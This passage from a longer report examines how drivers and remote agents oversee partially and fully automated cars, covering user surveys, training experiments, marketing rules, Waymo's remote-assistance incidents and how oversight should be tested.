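IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. Fifty-three percent of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Users of all three were more likely to eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted. Some also thought that activities they considered unsafe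 with the system off became safe with it on, and Super Cruise users were the most likely to think so.

That belief is partly right, because a car that keeps its lane is less likely to drift off the road while its driver texts. The car offers much less protection against hitting a stopped vehicle that its sensors don't register. Most drivers rarely encounter this situation, so months of ordinary driving won't correct the belief.

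The names of automated systems contribute to drivers' confusion about what the systems can do. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) describes a survey that asked more than 2,000 drivers what would be safe while using Level 2 systems, which were identified by name but not by brand. For "Autopilot", 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other four names. Six percent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others.

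According to Consumer Watchdog, Tesla objected that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. That description is fair, since the survey measured first impressions. But the later survey questioned Autopilot users, and two in five were comfortable treating the car as self-driving.

The two surveys also suggest that a system's name is only part of the explanation. Fewer people took the name "Super Cruise" to mean that they could let go of the wheel, although it was the only one of the five systems designed for that. But its owners were the most likely to treat their car as self-driving. They may have learned this from driving hands-free, or from television commercials in which drivers clapped along to a song. Owners of the different systems also differed in age and sex, which may explain part of the gap.

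*What's in a name?*, the paper on the name survey, concludes that a name alone cannot properly instruct drivers. A name's meaning can also change. In 2017 "Drive Pilot" was a Level 2 system in the Mercedes E-Class, and Mercedes later gave the same name to its Level 3 system. An owner who moved from one to the other would have had a different duty under the same name.

### What Tesla drivers told interviewers

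Some drivers know what they are supposed to do and still don't do it. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2025) analysed 99 interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving. Tesla had warned FSD Beta users that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel.

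Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on clear motorways and jiggled it whenever the car prompted them. Another no longer paid full attention on roads they knew. But the drivers who talked about responsibility agreed that it was theirs, and one expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot.

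Many of the drivers were more alert with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One said they let their guard down with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes. The drivers knew that both systems needed supervision, so ignorance of the rule cannot explain the difference. They had apparently learned from experience how closely to watch each system, much as the people in Parasuraman's experiment checked a consistently reliable routine less often.

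The interviews can't show how common these habits are. The researchers found participants mainly through online Tesla groups and counted only those who mentioned a habit. Drivers may also have under-reported their lapses, because questions such as whether they were "typically fully attentive" invite a yes.

### What a user has to know

A user needs to know five things about the system before switching it on. The answers depend on the car, and those below are examples from systems and rules described earlier.

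| What the user must know | Level 2 example | Level 3 example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their present duty | Watch the road, even with hands off the wheel | Stay awake, belted and ready to drive, but look away if they like |
| The operating conditions | Mapped motorways | Motorways with separated carriageways, up to a set speed |
| Typical failures | The car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, or low sun may blind its cameras | The car may miss debris and so never ask for help |
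| What a takeover request looks and sounds like | There may be no request | A light with a sound, a vibration or both, growing stronger within four seconds |
| What happens if they ignore it | Warnings grow stronger, and the car may slow down or lock the feature | After about ten seconds the car begins to stop, perhaps in its lane |

The SAE level supplies only the first of these, and only to someone who has memorised the definitions. Two cars at the same level can behave quite differently. Suppose a driver turns the wheel slightly to avoid a pothole. In the versions that IIHS asked about, all of them Level 2, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept steering along with the driver, GM's Super Cruise paused until the driver had finished, and Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering. A driver who changes from the Nissan to the Tesla and expects the steering to continue could let the car drift out of its lane.

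Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, add that parts of one system can work at different levels of automation, which makes the system hard to classify. Teaching drivers "on this road, with this symbol showing, you must watch" is more useful than teaching them the scale of levels.

Drivers also need to be taught what the display icons mean. In the other experiment that IIHS reported in 2019, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of the E-Class and said what its systems were doing. Half had first received a short explanation of the icons. Most of those without the explanation struggled to tell when the steering assistance was inactive. Many of those who received it could tell, but they often couldn't explain why the assistance had stopped. Most people in both groups were also confused when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was still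 out of range. A short lesson can teach drivers what a grey icon means, but they need more teaching to understand that the car may not have detected something they can plainly see.

### How people learn, and how they would like to

Most drivers learn to use these systems by trial and error. They can find the button that switches the system on this way, but it is a poor way to learn about rare failures because a driver's first experience of one may end in a crash.

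The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) examined which training materials people would use if training were optional. Participants drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E for 107 miles (172 km), believing they were trying out a prototype. All of them had a flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. Participants were more likely to report using the interactive lessons than the video or the flip-book, and more than 80 percent of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them.

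The researchers chose a route with light traffic and started each lesson on a straight stretch where no cars were merging. A carmaker would have to reproduce those precautions on any road, or the lesson could distract a driver. The experiment measured only whether people took the lessons, not whether they drove better afterwards.

In focus groups for the same project, owners rejected demonstrations by dealership staff, although they liked learning in the car. Staff can also give wrong information in a briefing. Banks, Shaw and Large retell the researcher Mica Endsley's account of a Tesla service representative who at first told her that the automated systems were 100 percent reliable. This is one anecdote and may not be typical of dealers, but a carmaker that relies on briefings has to check what its staff tell people.

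### What training changes

An owner's manual can work well if people read it. *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (Merriman, Revell and Plant, 2023) compared three groups of 15 British drivers. One group received only a brief verbal description of the automation, another read a nine-page manual, and the third took a course of about 45 minutes. In the course, drivers judged 20 video clips, got feedback on each answer and learned the acronym RUDPA (recognise, understand, decide, prepare, act).

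Everyone then drove five motorway scenes in a simulator, two safe and three unsafe, and decided whether to switch on the automation. The car was designed to drive itself in good conditions and to need some monitoring in less reliable ones. The table shows how many drivers in each group wrongly judged an unsafe scene to be safe.

| Unsafe scene | No training | Manual | Video course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
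| Potholes | 11 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Debris on the road | 6 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Glare | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| All three | 29 of 45 | 14 of 45 | 15 of 45 |

Both kinds of training roughly halved the dangerous decisions, and most of the improvement came from decisions about glare. Some untrained drivers reasoned that if they could see, so could the car, or that its sensors would see better than they did. One piece of information was enough to correct these beliefs. Potholes were harder. None of the ten course graduates who got the pothole scene wrong mentioned the road surface when explaining their choice. They may not have noticed the damage, or may have thought it didn't matter.

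People who took the course made no better decisions than those who read the manual, which most finished in about 15 minutes. The course group did find the decisions less mentally demanding and gave fuller reasons for them, which might help in heavy traffic. The comparison also overstates how well the manual would work in practice, because the experimenters had drivers sit down and read it, while an owner at home may never open it.

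Knowing more about the automation does not always lead to better driving. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. One compared basic instruction with versions that added feedback or advice on the driver's own role, and the other compared videos with lessons in a real car. Every type of training generally improved knowledge. Feedback helped most, and lessons in the car taught more than videos. But no type of training made drivers significantly better at deciding to switch the automation off in simulated situations that it could not handle reliably. With groups of 15 to 20 people, the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

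Training that rehearses a procedure has had clearer effects on what people do. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, taught drivers a routine called CHAT: check yourself, the hazards and the mirrors, assess the situation, then take over. Twenty-four people either took a narrated course on the routine or read a manual. They then rode in a simulated Level 3 car for ten minutes and got 60 seconds' notice to prepare to drive.

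| Average per driver | CHAT course | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mirror checks, from automated driving to the end of the handover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time from notice to first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Time from notice to dropping the other activity | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |

Ten of the 11 CHAT drivers whose glances the researchers could assess noticed a car following dangerously close behind, compared with three people in the group that read the manual. The manual readers were slower to put their activity aside, but they still had almost half a minute left, so the delay was not dangerous in itself, though missing the car behind could have been. The course did not measurably change steering or speed control, which it had not tried to teach.

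Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested whether practising takeovers adds anything to lessons alone, using 48 new drivers in a Level 3 simulator. One group learned only how to operate the system. Another also studied crashes, the system's limits and their legal responsibility. A third group had those lessons and then rehearsed a takeover four times, with feedback after each attempt. All the drivers later had to take over before roadworks or fog, with six or ten seconds' warning, while doing sums or a memory task on a screen.

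Both groups with extra lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the basic group. Drivers who also rehearsed took over no sooner than those who only had the extra lessons, but they kept closer to the lane centre than the basic group and found the takeover less demanding. They also looked at their mirrors more before the takeover request than either of the other groups.

Before the request, drivers with the extra lessons spent 15 percentage points less of their time looking at the activity screen than the basic group, and those who had also rehearsed spent 23 points less. The rehearsed group also completed fewer sums. The extra training had made drivers behave a little more like Level 2 drivers, which is safer but gives up some of the free time that Level 3 offers. The experimenter who taught the groups knew which training each person had received.

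The emphasis of a lesson matters as well as its form. A lesson about limitations might teach that the car can miss a stopped vehicle, while one about responsibility would teach drivers to watch for stopped vehicles and brake, whatever the car does. DeGuzman (2023) compared these approaches in a simulator with an attention monitoring system that reminded people to watch the road. Only the responsibility training reduced long glances at another task and led people to take over sooner when a conflict was developing. The published version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports added benefits for events the training had covered, so a course should include the failures most likely to kill someone.

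Long lists of limitations can also make drivers, particularly novices, less interested in using the systems, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. That helps if it deters people who would misuse the systems, but it can also deter people who would use them well.

The experiments by Merriman, Shaw and Wang and their colleagues all tested people soon after the training, so they can't show how much anyone remembers a month later. The closest evidence is a week of simulated Level 3 commutes that Shaw and colleagues describe, and it is discouraging. People got better at controlling the car after a takeover, but they put less and less effort into finding out what was going on around them, even though they had received specific instructions about this at the start. Practice helped them correct the control mistakes they could feel, but they checked their surroundings less because nothing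 bad happened when they didn't.

### Rules on names, advertising and training

Governments have mostly tried to stop carmakers from giving people a false idea of what the automation can do. In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state. The department dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing.

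Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further on paper. It lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised self-driving vehicles, and makes it an offence for a business to use those terms to promote anything else. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. This is useful because a list of reserved terms can't cover every slogan, or images such as a driver clapping along to a song in a commercial.

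In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do. According to Wang and colleagues, the Ministry of Public Security also issued guidelines that year, after several fatal crashes, directing carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems thoroughly.

Neither the California case nor the British marketing offences makes training a condition of use. American and British authorities have recommended user education without requiring it. The Chinese guidelines come closer, but as Wang and colleagues describe them, they require carmakers to offer training, which is weaker than a rule that the system stays off until the driver has passed a course.

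In *Certified to Drive*, Parekh (2025) argues that training should be mandatory because drivers often do not understand the systems' limits well enough to intervene. A short lesson before first use is well justified because it costs little and can correct mistakes such as the one about glare. A separate driving licence for automated cars would be harder to justify because none of these experiments shows that trained owners crash less often.

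### Drivers who know the rules and still look away

The main objection to training is that oversight often fails for reasons other than ignorance. The Tesla drivers in the Delft interviews knew that they were responsible. The Uber operator in Tempe had been trained. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, some drivers hit an obstacle they were watching, even though they had learned about the car's limits beforehand.

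These cases rule out training as the only safeguard. It may still help, because nobody knows how many more of the drivers in Victor's study would have crashed without the explanation. DeGuzman's results also suggest that training can add to the benefit of monitoring, since people who had learned about their responsibility behaved better even when a system was already reminding them to look up.

Whether a lesson can help depends on why the person makes the mistake.

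| Mistake | Can education correct it? | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking that the name means the car drives itself | Largely, if advertising does not contradict the lesson | Accurate names |
| Thinking that glare does not affect the car | Yes, at least for a short time | A system that refuses to switch on in glare |
| Misreading an icon | Often, but people may still not know why the mode changed | A clearer display |
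| Taking over without checking the mirrors | Yes, in the short term, through a practised routine | More warning |
| Expecting the car to brake, despite knowing that it might not | Only partly | Better emergency braking, and rehearsal of silent failures |
| Watching less after months without a failure | Probably not for long | Driver monitoring |
| Choosing to text, or trying to defeat the monitoring | Only if the driver did not understand the risk | Monitoring that is hard to fool, and a lockout |
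| Falling asleep | No, though it can persuade people not to set off tired | Detection, and a car that can stop safely |

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* reports that some owners try to get around attention reminders and lockouts, but that most users surveyed found such safeguards helpful and felt safer with them. IIHS also found that most came to see lockouts this way once someone explained their purpose. So education can make the other safeguards more acceptable, even where it can't replace them.

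### A short course

The following course would take about 20 minutes, and the car would keep the automation off until the driver passed. The length and the pass marks are proposals that have yet to be tested.

1. **Duty, in the parked car (three minutes).** The car shows each of its modes exactly as it appears on the road, and the driver says whether they may look away. A car with both Level 2 and Level 3 features shows the change from one to the other several times.
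2. **Conditions and failures (seven minutes).** The driver watches short clips of real roads and decides whether to use the system. The clips include glare, a stopped vehicle, debris and roadworks, and the driver gets an explanation after every answer.
3. **Signals (two minutes).** The car plays its actual warnings, including the seat vibration, and shows what it will do if nobody responds.
4. **Rehearsal (eight minutes).** A Level 3 user practises putting down a phone, looking at the road and mirrors, and taking the wheel. A Level 2 driver practises on clips in which the car fails without any warning and must press the brake in time. Both can do this in the parked car with the driving controls disconnected from the motor and wheels.

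To pass, the driver should answer every question about duty correctly, because confusing "watch" with "look away" is always dangerous. The clips need a stricter standard than an average score, such as requiring the driver to reject all of six unsafe scenes. Merriman's trained drivers rejected about two-thirds of the unsafe scenes they met. A driver with that chance of rejecting each one would pass only about 9 percent of the time (2/3 to the sixth power), while a driver with a 95 percent chance would pass about 74 percent of the time. Those who fail can try again with different clips. The test also needs a few safe scenes, or a driver could pass by rejecting everything.

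In the rehearsal, a Level 3 user should complete the sequence in the right order three times in a row, with the phone out of their hands before they steer. They should not pass on speed alone. A Level 2 driver should brake in time in all three unannounced failures.

The car should link a passed course to the driver's profile or phone, so that a spouse, a renter or the next owner also takes the course. In the AAA Foundation's experiment, 66 to 74 percent of participants, depending on the type of training, said they would use it in a rental car.

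A software update can make what drivers were taught out of date. If an update changes the driver's duty, the operating conditions, a warning or how the car responds to steering, the automation should stay off until the driver has seen the change and answered a question about it. Tesla's 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert would have required this. An update that only improves the maps should not require a lesson, because unnecessary lessons would teach drivers to tap through later ones.

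Nobody knows how quickly the training fades, so the manufacturer should repeat two or three of the clips after one month and again after six. It should then compare the driver's answers with what the driver monitoring system records on the road. If a driver still answers correctly but looks away more each month, the car should respond with earlier warnings or a lockout rather than another lesson.

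## Overseeing driverless cars from a distance

Passengers in a driverless taxi need no training because they take no part in the driving. The people who can intervene work in offices, sometimes on another continent, and usually aren't watching the car.

### Driving, advising and supervising

Staff elsewhere can do three different jobs, which the public often confuses.

| | Remote driving | Remote assistance | Fleet supervision |
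| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the person does | Steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link | Answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself | Decides where and when cars run, sends crews to fetch them and deals with the emergency services |
| Effect of a delay | The car may hit something | The car waits, perhaps in a traffic lane | A problem spreads to more cars |

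Waymo told Congress that it does not use remote driving. In rare cases, some of its American staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but they had done this only in training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 16 km/h, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who questioned seven companies in February 2026.

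Waymo's agents can suggest that a car take a particular path or lane, as SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that agents respond when a car sends a request rather than monitoring cars continuously, and that the car's software may reject their advice. This spares them the long, uneventful watch that the Tempe operator had to keep. But each agent has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene, and a mistake may go unnoticed if the car doesn't send a request.

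A car that misreads a situation may not detect a problem, and so may not request remote help. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Waymo's cars also entered closed motorway lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. California barred them from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

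### What the car has to decide alone

Waymo says the median one-way delay on its link is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Sending the picture to the agent and the answer back therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before counting the agent's reaction time. Even if an agent in the United States were already watching and reacted as quickly as the attentive drivers in Gold and colleagues' experiment, who took about 1.23 seconds, a car going 50 km/h would travel about 21 metres before it began to brake.

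On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl ran out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of an empty Waymo going 27 km/h. The car braked by itself, hit her and stopped almost at once, and she reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo says the car had slowed to under 10 km/h before it hit her. Slowing that much at 7 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds, less than half the time even an agent who was watching would have needed to start braking.

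The car has to avoid collisions by itself, and it has to reach a safe place by itself if the link fails. A remote agent can help once the car has stopped, or while it can safely keep going. Markey has said that Waymo's overseas staff "may need to intervene in a split second". If a car depended on such split-second help, moving the job to America would save only about 0.2 seconds per exchange, which would not make the car safe.

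### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop.

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to reconstruct what happened next. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed on the Waymo's right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still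 out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

Two of the four conditions for a meaningful intervention were clearly met. The agent had time, because the Waymo was stationary and could have waited for the bus to leave. The agent also had working control over the car, since their answer set it moving. The other two conditions are whether the agent could tell what was happening and whether they were able and willing to do the job properly.

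The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or how long they took to answer. The three cars in the lane beside the bus passed between it and the Waymo and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. A still picture could also have caught the flashing lights between flashes. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence played a part. Neither is a likely explanation for an agent in Michigan, where Waymo's connection is usually faster than overseas and staff would normally hold an American licence. There is also no public evidence that the agent was careless.

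The wording of the question made it easier to make a mistake. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so "No" could have meant that it was another vehicle or that its lights were off. The agent also had to label an object without being told in the question that the car would drive past if the answer was no. An agent who was asked "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" might have looked for children as well as lights. A better prompt would have separate questions about the lights and the stop arms, include "I can't tell" as an answer, and show what the car will do next.

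All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. A car can reject a remote agent's advice when its own sensors contradict it, for example if a suggested path runs through a parked van. Rejecting bad advice is much harder when the car has requested help because its software cannot resolve the situation. The software then has little basis for rejecting the answer, and a wrong answer does the most harm in these cases.

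Even a very accurate agent may not be enough. Suppose cars ask agents whether 1,000 stopped school buses have their signals on, 900 of them do, and the agents are wrong 2 percent of the time. The agents will answer "No" 116 times, and 18 of those answers, or about one in six, will be wrong. If two agents had to agree before the car moved, fewer than one "No" in 250 would be wrong, provided that their mistakes were independent. However, two people looking at the same blocked view would probably make the same mistake. Moving off wrongly could kill a child, while waiting would delay the car by perhaps half a minute, so the car should have stayed where it was until it had stronger evidence than one agent's "No". It should also have kept checking for the stop arms as it moved off.

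### What has changed since

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for a different reason. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they might be in its way and moved off to clear the road. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The correction keeps a car waiting for a bus with active signals, so it would probably not have helped in January, when an agent had told the car that no signals were active.

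In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, before the January incident, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote assistance played at school buses, what criteria agents used to let a car proceed, and how the company changed the agents' interface.

A Waymo passed another loading school bus in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the known violations came after the recall. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation must be recorded to lead to a citation.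 Austin's buses have cameras that record violations, while reports in Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. Waymo did not address whether its agents are now asked a different question. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which points to a final report in early 2027.

The decision that allowed the most time for human judgement was about supervising the fleet. In November 2025 the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to stand down when it has proof that its cars are breaking the law. He adds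 that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the school district reported a reduction, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars do perhaps ten times worse. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars have met, a figure NHTSA requested in its December letter. But Waymo could have granted the district's request without resolving it, by giving up a few hours' business near schools each day.

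### What companies have disclosed about their agents

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The ratio has probably changed since, because the two recalls in November covered 4,488 cars. China long required about one remote operator for every three cars but has since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress (2026).

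Waymo's ratio limits how much help its cars can be getting, but it doesn't show how often they need it. Waymo was providing 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. Seventy agents working without a pause could give each ride, including the empty driving around it, about 1.8 minutes of attention. That is too little time for them to be driving the cars remotely. Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help, but 1.8 minutes is also enough for ten answers of ten seconds each.

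All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often that is. All but Aurora and Tesla gave figures for the delay on their links.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

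*A dash means that the Senate report gives no figure.*

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A few tenths of a second hardly matter when a car is stopped. The wait for a free agent and the time the agent needs to understand the scene matter much more, but the Senate report has no figures for either.

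Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold a local driving licence instead of an American one. None of the other six companies uses overseas agents. Waymo checks its agents' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. A separate team, based only in the United States, handles collisions and works with the emergency services. It is reasonable to want agents to know American road rules, some of which, such as those on school buses, differ from other countries' rules. However, the Austin mistake was made in an American office, and a test on the rules would check agents' knowledge more directly than a licence does.

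Markey's office argues that frequent requests for remote help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. But a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one, so judging cars only by the number of requests could reward the wrong design. Regulators would learn more from the longest waits, the share of wrong answers, and how often a car blocked traffic while waiting. In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing a bill on remote agents' location and qualifications, connection delays, and reporting (Markey's office, 2026).

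### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but at the time they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

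Cars waiting for an answer stood at junctions and in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of two minutes or more. Just over 800 cars entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some reports mistakenly give 1,593 as the number of cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

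The city struggled to reach anyone who could move the cars. It called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve, and two more that emergency responders moved by hand.

A small staff can serve a large fleet because cars usually ask for help at different times and for unrelated reasons. In a power cut, they all have the same problem at once. If 300 cars ask for help together, 50 agents are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits three minutes. It then drives to the next unlit traffic light and may have to ask again. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can make such delays keep growing, and that agents have to release cars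 that block one another in the right order. An agent who deals with one car at a time may not see that it is stuck behind another.

Smith, a law scholar, also questions whether a car that behaves like this belongs at Level 4. It qualifies if it keeps moving safely while it waits or reaches a place of low risk. But if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he argues that Level 3 may be the better label. In that case, the remote agent is in practice the car's fallback, and the company needs enough agents for the worst day.

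Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents and now ranks problems by priority, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives would not say how many staff they had added. The software change is probably more effective because it removes requests for human help instead of answering them faster. However, it also removes a human check, so Waymo has to show that the cars judge these junctions well enough alone. A state law required companies, by July 2026, to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds.

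None of this would help much if the mobile network failed too. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. A convincing test would be to cut the link to several hundred cars at once and count how many clear the road by themselves.

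### What riders can do

Riders in a Waymo can use the passenger screen or the phone app to ask the car to pull over, and can call the company's support staff. Riders cannot steer or brake, and the car chooses where to stop.

The case for giving riders more control is that they are at the scene. They may notice smoke, an officer's signal or a cone across the lane before anyone in a control room does, and they can respond without the delay of a remote connection. They also bear the consequences of a bad decision. During the power cut, Waymo did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That is sensible for most riders, but not for one who would rather walk.

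However, a rider may be drunk, asleep or ten years old, and a frightened one might stop the car in a motorway lane. Someone who has been reading for half an hour has less information about the traffic than the car has. A steering wheel or brake pedal would bring back the handover that Level 4 is meant to avoid, and might lead a court to ask why the rider did not use it. Riders also can't oversee an empty car, and the cars in Austin and Santa Monica were empty.

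The risk of giving riders a control depends on what it does. A button that makes a moving car stop instantly is dangerous, while one that keeps a stationary car where it is would usually only delay the trip. A rider who saw a school bus's stop arm could press that second button to keep the car stopped until another agent had looked. Riders could also have a button to report a problem, which would alert an agent even when the car's software had detected nothing wrong. Neither button should make the rider responsible for watching the road.

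## Testing whether the oversight works

An assessor deciding whether to accept a design needs to know how often its users will fail to act when they need to. The manufacturer usually supplies much of the evidence, and even an honest test can make a design look safer than it is.

### Where to run the test

| Setting | What it measures well | What it flatters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | How many different people respond to the same dangerous event | The scenario, which is often simpler than real traffic |
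| Car secretly driven by a hidden person | How people behave when they believe a real car is driving itself | The automation, because the hidden driver has no sensor faults and issues every request on time |
| Test track | Braking and steering in a real car near a dummy obstacle | The surroundings, because the next lane is usually empty and people expect something to happen |
| Supervised road trial | The actual system in real traffic | The supervision, because the driver is trained or has an experimenter alongside |

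Simulator results depend heavily on the set-up. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 papers, grouped experiments with similar conditions and compared their results. Participants took over faster and had fewer crashes in simple experiments that used low-fidelity simulators and had no side activity. These simulators have a gaming wheel and pedals in front of ordinary monitors, while higher-fidelity ones put the participant in a real or mock car surrounded by projected video.

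The low-fidelity equipment, easy scenario and lack of distraction occurred together, so the review cannot separate their effects. Only five studies relied entirely on low-fidelity simulators, but an assessor should still treat a fast average response time from such a set-up as a best case.

The definition of a takeover also affects the result. One experiment in the review counted braking as a response once it reached 2 percent of maximum brake pressure, and two others used 10 percent. The assessor should set the definitions and the pass marks before seeing any data.

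A manufacturer could test hundreds of people in a simulator, repeat a few scenarios on a track with the real car, and then follow owners on the road for some months. If people respond a second later on the track than in the simulator, the assessor should distrust the simulator's response times for events too dangerous to stage on the track.

### What to measure and what counts as a pass

All 36 papers reported takeover times, but only nine reported how close drivers came to a collision and only eight counted crashes. Four of those eight recorded no crashes, while in the others up to 60 percent of drivers crashed. An average takeover time can hide a group of drivers who crash more often than the rest. In one experiment, drivers classified as high-risk from their gaze patterns crashed 45 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for low-risk drivers.

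The pass marks below are proposals for a Level 3 design, except for the last, which matters most at Level 2.

| Measure | What to count | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slowest takeovers | Users who have not taken control by the time the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Missed requests | Users who never respond, even to the strongest warning | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, with a safe stop every time |
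| Collisions | Any contact in the minute after the request, including with vehicles alongside or behind | None in events that attentive people avoid when driving by hand |
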